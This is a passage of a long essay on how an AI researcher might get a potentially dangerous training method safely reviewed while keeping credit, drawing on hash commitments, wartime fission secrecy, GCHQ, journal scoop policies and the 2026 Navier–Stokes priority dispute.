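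The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI kept working with METR. In November, the company announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards. Written protocols cover publication and discussions with employees. Many safety researchers told reporters that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet a pledge by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

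The three also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Nobody appears to have measured this, but similar complaints had been made before. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Later that year, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a report that at least two employees left over the company's reluctance to publish unwelcome economic findings. These accounts come mostly from people who had fallen out with the company.

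### The case for secrecy

A company has good reasons not to let individual employees decide which outsiders to trust. An employee acting for safety and one helping a competitor might send the same file. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. A company that ignored unauthorised disclosures would also find it harder to argue in court that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

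Secrecy can be a safety measure too. If Ruth's method does make models impossible to supervise, her employer protects the public by telling as few people as possible. The company also needs an advantage over its competitors to pay for research, and a small company may have little to sell except know-how. But the same rules keep out people who could tell the company that it is wrong about a danger.

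Commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate when a company delays publication. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Current and former staff said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, a competitor's product, out of concern that it would look hostile. A person close to the company replied that it routinely publishes security research and does not block papers for discussing vulnerabilities.

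An embargo like this weakens a researcher's claim to priority more than a short safety review would. An outside review completed during the embargo would add no delay, so a company that already holds its papers for six months cannot easily argue that a two-month review would take too long. It could still object to the risk of a leak.

### When owners limit publication and inspection

An owner can sometimes silence researchers who never worked for it or signed an agreement with it. In 2012, Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a secret algorithm in the chip that lets a car check for the right key before it starts. They had worked out the algorithm from a program sold online for copying car keys. They told the chip's manufacturer about the weaknesses roughly nine months before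 they planned to present their paper at a security conference in August 2013.

Volkswagen, which used the chip in millions of cars, and Thales, which had rights in the algorithm, asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing the algorithm. In June 2013, the judge granted a temporary injunction. He thought that whoever wrote the key-copying program had probably obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. He gave the danger of car theft more weight than the public interest in academic research. The companies would have accepted a paper without the algorithm, but the researchers refused because they considered it essential to their argument.

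The paper appeared in August 2015, two years late, after the two sides negotiated the removal of one sentence. A reviewer of an AI method could face a similar order if an employee shared the method with her without permission. She might then be unable to warn anyone except the authorities.

Ownership also limits what developers have to reveal under the new AI laws. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and requires reports on new frontier models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also allows redactions for trade secrets.

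In the European Union, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which regulates these models. They publish only summaries, where these are needed to manage the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. This lets the regulator read the material without competitors seeing it, but it also prevents university researchers and other independent experts from reading it.

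Redaction may matter less than which documents the law requires. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, which they can do without explaining how they train their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record their training methods and give the AI Office this documentation on request. The Office must protect any trade secrets in it. But these duties generally apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches that market. A regulator might therefore not learn about a method like Ruth's until her company had begun to sell the results.

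### What Ruth should ask for

Ruth has found an assignment clause in her contract, no outside funder and no co-authors at other institutions. Her employer owns the method and has not yet filed for a patent. She should ask for written permission from somebody with authority to give it, probably the chief executive or the company's lawyer. The permission should name the reviewer, the material she may show and the channel she may use. It should also cover follow-up questions, because the reviewer will almost certainly have some and she could break the rules by answering them without permission.

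She can make the request easier to grant by asking the company to file a provisional patent application first and by proposing a reviewer who will sign an NDA. She could also offer to begin with test results and samples of the models' written reasoning, without the training recipe. If the company still refuses, she can raise the danger with its directors or ask her own lawyer whether any whistleblower law applies.

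She could also study the general problem of supervising models whose reasoning people cannot read, using published models and nothing from her employer. She would need the company's agreement to publish it, but she could argue that it revealed no secret. She should still choose the topic carefully, because a competitor might wonder why someone at a company that builds reasoning models had suddenly become interested in it.

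## Recording priority before anyone sees the method

Once her employer has agreed to a review, Ruth should record that she has the method before the reviewer sees it. If a rival then publishes the same method, or the reviewer leaks it, she can show that she already had it.

A private record of a discovery is weaker than priority itself. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases a discovery to the world, and validation, when other scientists assess its accuracy and importance. A private record achieves neither, but it can support a researcher's later claim to a share of the credit. It matters most if somebody took the idea from her.

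### Sealed deposits, receipt dates and patent filings

Long before computers, scientists had ways to record the date of a discovery without revealing it. In 1610, Galileo sent other astronomers an anagram of a sentence reporting that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. Because the same letters can form several sentences, a dishonest author could choose afterwards which discovery to claim.

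A sealed deposit avoids this problem. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes since the eighteenth century, and France's patent office offers an electronic version. The institution dates the document and keeps it closed until the depositor asks for it. The depositor has to trust the institution to keep the document safe and the service running. The UN's intellectual property agency, for example, opened a service for dating digital files in 2020 and closed it in 2022.

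Journals also record the date they receive a paper. That date is convincing because the editor has no stake in it, but the editor and referees read the paper, and in AI the referees may work for competitors.

A provisional patent application also gives Ruth's company an official date. It is the only one of these records that helps the company win a patent. Since 2013, US law has generally favoured the first inventor to file over the first to invent, so a sealed envelope from January would not defeat a rival's application from February.

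### How to make a commitment

A commitment is a short published code that can later be used to prove a document existed on a certain date, without revealing the document in the meantime. Ruth can make one with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash except to guess files until one matches.

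Ruth would take these steps:

1. She writes a document, D, that describes the method, reports her test results and names the inventors.
2. Her computer generates a random number, R, of 256 bits.
3. She puts R in front of D and computes C = SHA-256(R ‖ D), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. She publishes C somewhere that records the date, and keeps exact copies of R and D.
5. When she is ready, she reveals R and D. Anybody can repeat the calculation and check that the result is C.

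The random number keeps a competitor from finding her claim by guessing. Suppose she left it out and hashed a single sentence, such as "Pruning the written working makes reasoning models ten times cheaper to train." A competitor who suspected something of the kind could list 10,000 techniques, 100 possible savings and 1,000 ways of wording the sentence. One good graphics card can hash all billion combinations in about a second. If one hash matched C, the competitor would know her claim. With the random number in front, the competitor would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values of R for each candidate sentence, which would take a billion graphics cards more than 10⁵⁰ years.

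Ruth cannot easily cheat either. To swap in a better document later, she would have to prepare two documents with the same hash beforehand. The best general method known would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take the same billion cards roughly ten trillion years.

The inventors' names belong in the document because anyone can copy a published hash and claim to have made it. Ruth also has to keep the file unchanged, since saving it in another format would change the hash. If she lost R, she could prove nothing. Both files hold or protect company secrets, so she should not keep them at home. But if they exist only on her work computer, she will lose them along with her job, so the company's lawyer could keep a second copy.

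She can also commit to a document in parts. She hashes each part with its own random number, then publishes a hash of the list of hashes. Later she could reveal her test results, along with their random number and the list of hashes, while keeping the training recipe hidden.

If Ruth posted a hash under her own name, competitors would learn that she had something worth protecting. Services such as OpenTimestamps avoid this by combining many people's hashes into one and recording it in the Bitcoin ledger. Her name would not appear until she revealed the document.

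### Commitments by AI laboratories

In 2026, Anthropic used commitments for flaws in other people's software that were dangerous to describe before they were fixed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that one of the company's models had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 percent of which remained unpatched. They printed hashes of documents about some of these flaws and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

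By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes in a public ledger of software flaws. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after reporting it, and names the software only when the time allowed for fixing it runs out. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates it, but the list doesn't include a random number to make the contents harder to guess. That probably matters little here, because an outsider would have to guess pages of technical detail exactly, but it would be a poor model for a one-sentence claim, which is easier to guess.

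The ledger's dates would not settle a priority dispute. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic could rely only on the day somebody outside the company first saw the hash. For the same reason, Ruth should get her date from a third party.

There seem to be no public examples of a laboratory making a cryptographic commitment to an unpublished training method. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact times of discovery. The statement contained no hashes. If the companies ever dispute who found the weaknesses first, the government's record of when each one reported may be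 the best evidence.

The discovery also affects how Ruth should date her own work. The companies did not name the affected cryptography, but they said the new quantum-resistant US standards are safe. One of those standards is built from hash functions, including SHA-256, so her commitment should still hold. Many commercial timestamps depend on older digital signatures, which may be less safe, so she should record the hash in at least one place that does not rely on them.

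### What a commitment cannot prove

A commitment does not show that a claim is correct. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Outside security firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 suspected flaws that they had reviewed for Anthropic by November, and a hash of a mistaken report looks just like a hash of a sound one. (A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could in principle establish some facts about a sealed document.)

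A hash also does not show that its author made only one commitment. Someone who commits to both "the first team will win" and "the second team will win" can reveal whichever is right. Ruth could commit to twenty untested training ideas, wait for a rival to show that one works, and reveal that one. Including test results in the document would make this much harder. So would a public ledger like Anthropic's, which never deletes a hash and gives an edited report a new entry, so readers can count the commitments the company has not opened. Readers can't count them if the service hides who made each hash. Hiding that she has a secret therefore conflicts with showing that she made only one claim, but Ruth could mostly do both by telling the reviewer, in confidence, about every commitment she has made.

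A date also cannot prove that somebody worked independently. In the dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI says that it finished checking its proof on September 6 and then offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck described the company's solution to the related Euler problem as totally different from theirs. Its Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a similar method, though Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it. A commitment from August would have proved what the two mathematicians had by then, but not whether any of it reached OpenAI. A sealed log of everything that went into the model would be more useful for settling that question than a sealed proof.

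### The uranium papers, 1934 to 1946

The best-documented attempt to combine secrecy with credit comes from nuclear physics. Weart (1976) reconstructed it from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. The discoveries were much more like methods than finished products, because anyone who read about them could use them.

In 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, began to think about nuclear chain reactions. If a particle striking an atom's nucleus released two more particles, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the energy would grow enormously. He patented the idea, which was the only way he could control its use, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The reactions he had in mind would not have worked. Leading British physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and suspected that he wanted the patent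 for money. In 1935, he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, but nothing came of the proposal.

The danger became real when scientists discovered that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission. Szilard heard the news in New York in January 1939 and urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play it down. Szilard thought it was safer to assume it would happen.

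On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, to warn him that fission might lead to bombs. He said he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team heard nothing more for weeks and assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March it published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could carry a chain reaction.

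Fermi and Szilard had reached the same result independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper arrived, he argued that there was no secret left. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial figure.

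On March 31, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until publication was certain to do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately. According to Weart, the papers would go to the journals only to certify priority. This added protection for authors' credit to the scheme Szilard had proposed in 1935.

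The plan quickly won support. Two prominent British physicists backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but drafted a letter asking his institute to comply. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, could alert anyone else who submitted work on fission. Supporters also worried about fairness, and Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's friends, warned a British colleague that the Americans could lose out if they kept quiet while others published.

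Joliot refused, and Weart gives several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come first. They expected to need money to develop it, which might be hard to raise if others published the discoveries first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also thought the manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if everyone complied.

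An American news service made matters worse by mistakenly reporting that the Paris result merely confirmed an earlier one from Washington. The Washington group had seen only a harmless side effect of fission, but the French now had reason to think that the secret was already out and that someone else had taken the credit. They cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the mistake and asked again. Joliot replied that he favored publishing now.

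The plan collapsed, and Columbia released its papers. On April 22, Joliot's team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It led scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

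Joliot at first rejected secrecy, but in October 1939, after war had begun in Europe, he and his colleagues left a sealed envelope about chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences. The Academy opened it after the war.

In the United States, publication continued. Szilard raised the matter with a new government committee on uranium and asked for compensation as well as a recorded date. He wrote that for a physicist without a reputation, giving up publication without compensation was "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make", and he suggested adding to such people's salaries, perhaps from a special fund. The committee did very little. In April 1940, an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

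Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group's work, eventually asked Fermi to comply. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly and gave carbon up in favour of a scarce form of hydrogen. Weart thinks publishing the correct value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

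In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium. They had not noticed its connection with bombs, and other physicists, some as far away as Britain, protested. By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a workable arrangement. Through a committee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a few readers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in 1945, dates Breit's proposal to April rather than around the beginning of June.

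The censorship of American fission research was complete within weeks, without any government order. *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975) records some of Breit's recollections of how it worked. He described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes to keep uranium out of its name. He left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him, and he relied on people who had no official clearance. Ruth's reviewer should also give the review a dull name, since even a rumour of a review could help a rival.

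The discovery of plutonium tested Breit's promise. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent the *Physical Review* a letter about a suspected new element. Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy sent a second letter in March confirming it. The journal held both for five years. In 1945, Smyth could still only hope that such authors would receive proper professional credit.

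In March 1946, Tate prepared to print 18 withheld letters and articles. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes his correspondence about whether he should. All the authors favoured publication. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the wartime bomb project's declassification committee, told him that the papers belonged to their authors and that nobody had a legal duty to ask permission. Tolman added that a prudent editor would still seek advice. The plutonium letters appeared in April with their 1941 dates. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

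### Whether credit or war made the difference

War seems to have mattered much more than credit. The plan of March 1939 failed even though it offered authors a certified date, while Breit's plan offered much the same in 1940 and succeeded as German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission soon after war broke out in September 1939, apparently without needing a promise of credit.

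Protecting credit may still have helped. In 1939, physicists in several countries accepted a plan that included it while their countries were at peace, although they had just watched Hitler take Prague. A receipt date addressed some of Joliot's fear of being eclipsed, but it could not replace research money or make him trust strangers to keep a bargain. Fermi objected mainly on principle, so no promise of credit would have satisfied him. Breit's plan also had a practical advantage unrelated to war, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers can post a paper without asking anybody.

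Breit's committee also protected credit in a way that Ruth cannot copy. It held back competitors' papers too, so a rival could not easily publish the same discovery in an American journal while the first team waited. A recorded date is much more useful under those conditions than in a field where only careful researchers wait.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for codes, lost credit for inventing public-key cryptography because GCHQ kept their work secret while people outside were free to publish. Public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic, lets two people send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a related method that lets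 two people agree on a secret key over a public channel.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, announced RSA, a system named after their initials and essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ did not reveal the earlier work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

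Historians now generally accept that the British mathematicians were first. The evidence for the dates was GCHQ's own internal papers, and an outside deposit would have strengthened it. But the five researchers at Stanford and MIT won Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, and RSA kept its name. They had made their discoveries independently and published them, which the GCHQ staff could not do. A commitment might get Ruth named as a co-discoverer if a rival published her method during a short review, but it would probably get her only a brief mention if her company kept the method secret for twenty years.

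### Scoop protection

Some journals now promise not to reject a paper just because a rival has published first. Under PLOS's *Complementary Research* policy, a rival's paper or preprint does not count against a study if it appears after the study is submitted or up to six months before. EMBO Press ignores rival papers that appear after the author has posted a preprint or submitted to the journal. EMBO's *new policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* describes a rule shared by a group of biology journals, which treat a preprint as evidence of priority.

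The six months that PLOS allows before submission would help Ruth most, because she could finish a two-month safety review before submitting. The journal would still consider her paper even if a rival had published on the review's first day. Most of the 21 percent citation penalty that Hill and Stein measured came from ending up in a less prestigious journal, so a similar promise from the leading journals could remove much of that penalty. A modelling study, *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), also supports scoop protection, but warns that faster journal decisions may encourage lower-quality research.

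AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which offer similar but narrower protection. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, told reviewers not to reject a submission because of work that had appeared online after March 1, about ten weeks before the deadline. ICLR, another leading conference, also excuses authors from comparing their work with very recent papers. Both conferences count back from a fixed deadline, and the big conferences' deadlines are often about four months apart. If Ruth missed one deadline and a rival posted a paper soon afterward, that paper could fall outside the protected period for the next deadline.

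The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* may suit Ruth better. It takes submissions all year, and its referees judge them mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, so a rival's earlier paper wouldn't necessarily get hers rejected. But it posts submissions publicly during review, so she would have to finish the safety review before submitting. Until then, her commitment would be her only outside proof of the date.

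## Choosing a reviewer who will neither compete nor suppress

With a date on record, Ruth has to decide who should see the method. She needs someone who can understand it, would gain little by using it and could not easily stop her from publishing it. Few candidates fit, partly because most organisations that review AI examine finished models.

### Who accepts methods

Ruth's employer is the easiest reviewer to reach. Members of an internal board can read the code and question the people who wrote it, and the company already owns anything they learn. Large companies routinely examine methods before letting staff publish. But the company profits from the method and can block publication, sometimes for reasons with little connection to danger. In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, a leader of the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take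 Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

In a gentler kind of internal review, Stanford University required applicants to one of its AI funding programmes to describe how their projects might harm society, and a panel of colleagues had to finish its review before they received the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Among the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects for review. This may be the most direct evidence that AI researchers will accept early review, but they were submitting plans, not finished discoveries, and their grants depended on taking part.

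A rival laboratory would understand Ruth's method best and gain most from it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results, but neither had to explain how it had trained its models. No laboratory appears to offer to review a competitor's unpublished training method.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research sell no competing models. But they depend on developers for access, which might make them reluctant to offend one, and they mostly test models rather than review techniques. In 2025, however, METR reviewed OpenAI's procedure for estimating how dangerous its open-weight models could become if someone retrained them for harm. That procedure was a technique for testing models, but the review shows that an evaluator can judge a technique from a description.

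Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly test models. Their staff may know about threats that are not public. The UK institute has no power to forbid publication, but a government reviewer may share a method with agencies that have more power or different aims.

Conference ethics reviewers see methods because authors submit whole papers. In 2020, NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers and sent 13 with strong technical reviews to ethics reviewers. It rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. A rejected paper can still be published elsewhere. By the time ethics reviewers see a paper, several referees have read it, some of whom may work for competitors.

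Ruth could also ask colleagues she trusts. They are quick and will look at anything, but their competence varies and they may be working on something similar.

| Reviewer | Accepts unpublished methods | Main conflict of interest | Power to block | Risk of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's board | Yes | Profits from the method | Complete | None, since it owns the method |
| Rival laboratory | No regular process | Competes with the inventor | None | High |
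| Non-profit evaluator | Rarely | Needs developers' cooperation | None, but can criticise in public | Low |
| Government institute | Rarely | National interests | Little itself, though other agencies may have more | Low commercially, but may share within government |
| Conference ethics process | Yes, after submission | Referees may compete | Its own proceedings only | Moderate |
| Trusted colleagues | Yes | Friendship or similar research | None | Depends on where they work |

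The reviewers who most readily accept methods for review tend to have a reason to use or block them. Ruth could partly avoid this problem by training a small model with her method and sending that model to an evaluator. The evaluator could then test, without learning the method, whether the model's written working still reveals bad behaviour.

### Secrecy policies at MIRI and Conjecture

Two AI safety groups have published rules for deciding which colleagues may hear about a dangerous idea. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone deliberately decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety. Its director, Nate Soares, argued that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about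 whether each new idea was safe to publish.

Two years later, MIRI said that the main research it had been keeping private had largely failed, meaning its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to focus on it. By 2024 the institute had turned mainly to policy and public communication. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher there, wrote in 2021 that staff had been discouraged from asking what their colleagues were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. The secrecy prevented outsiders from pointing out mistakes, though it may not have caused the research to fail.

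Conjecture, a London company, published a policy in July 2022 that sorted information into three levels: secret, for selected individuals; private, for a limited group such as the company's staff; and public. In 2023 the company announced a plan to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, but released few technical details.

Neither policy offered a service to outside inventors, and neither group has published enough for an outsider to tell whether it kept a dangerous method from spreading. The policies are still useful models for Ruth in one respect. If she consults colleagues, they should all know in advance exactly who else may hear about the method. Otherwise, each might reasonably tell one more trusted friend.

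### A reviewer who might compete

The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 shows how a competitor can react when it learns that somebody else has a result. The dispute was over mathematics, and nobody had asked OpenAI for a safety review, so the case is only indirect evidence about what a rival laboratory would do with a method it had agreed to examine.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge wanted to show that the equations of fluid motion allow a fluid's speed to become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. On August 15, they obtained this result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a computer-checked proof by August 22 and planned to write it up properly before releasing it.

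The rumour that reached OpenAI on September 1 was wrong about what had been solved. Sam Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Buckmaster and a collaborator had solved a related problem, and Buckmaster says the project was a private collaboration. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, which its executives said cost "millions of dollars".

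Buckmaster says he wrote to an OpenAI mathematician on September 3 to correct the rumour and say he and Alpöge would publish soon. The mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. By the time they spoke on September 6, OpenAI had its proof. Late on September 7, the pair released three papers earlier than they wanted, and Buckmaster described one as "AI slop". OpenAI announced its own result about twelve hours later. Even if the company copied nothing, the pair lost the time they had set aside to make their work readable.

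Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the forced version of the problem after hearing about their progress. He also said that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, had twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career.

Bubeck called the accusations false. TNW reports that he said he had never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. The two sides had discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. No independent body has tested either account. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster has called for an investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

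The main scientific question is whether OpenAI needed a tip to try a smooth outside force. Buckmaster argued that almost nobody else was using this approach, and that a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But two of the four official versions of the problem include such a force, and OpenAI says it gave different versions to separate groups of agents. The strategy was also partly public, so the agents could have found it in the published literature. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution closely follows one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and that OpenAI's paper cites their work.

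A second question is whether OpenAI's model learned from the drafts that Buckmaster had put into Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI denied having seen the pair's work. It said it was unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but it could not rule this out. De-identified data no longer shows who wrote it but can still contain the writer's ideas.

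Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company issued a firmer denial the next evening, but this denial covered only Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months. That period includes the August 15 breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project, which had lasted most of a year, so the two statements are compatible.

An anonymous Belgian researcher's essay, *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), distinguishes three possibilities. OpenAI might have used confidential drafts, which would be a serious breach. It might have learned only that a particular strategy was promising, which would be unfair because OpenAI could spend so much more on pursuing it. Or it might have found the strategy independently. The essay concludes that the public evidence is not enough to tell which happened.

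The second possibility worries Ruth most, because it requires no dishonesty. A reviewer at a rival laboratory would learn much more than a rumour could tell him. He might keep every promise and yet find it hard, when his team next chose what to try, to forget that the method works. If his laboratory later published something similar, it could not easily prove that it had worked independently, and Ruth could not prove otherwise. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote on Mastodon that incentives may now favour "no longer sharing any promising research directions", according to Live Science.

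The earlier formula for Ruth's expected loss gives a rough idea of how much she would have to trust a rival. Suppose a rival laboratory could finish the review in one month, while a non-profit would need two and have a 3 percent chance of leaking the method. At the earlier rate of 5 percent a month and the measured 21 percent penalty, Ruth would lose an average of 2.6 percent of her credit by choosing the non-profit. The rival would be the better choice only if its chance of using or leaking the idea was below about 8 percent. If that chance was 30 percent, Ruth would lose an average of 7 percent of her credit, and her employer would lose about a third of the method's value as a secret. The 3 and 30 percent figures are invented, but a rival would have to be very trustworthy to make up for its interest in the result.

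The dispute also shows that a researcher can disclose work to a competitor without choosing that competitor as a reviewer. Mills explains that OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had used. Before Ruth uses a rival's AI tool to write up her method, she should find out which terms apply to her.

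### A reviewer who might suppress

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s it was probably better qualified than anyone to judge whether a new cryptographic method was dangerous. It also had a strong reason to object to good ones, since foreign governments might use them.

University researchers began to publish powerful new methods in the mid-1970s. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee later found he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, and the government did nothing. Martin Hellman of Stanford, whose work Meyer had objected to, had already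 tried not to interfere with the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

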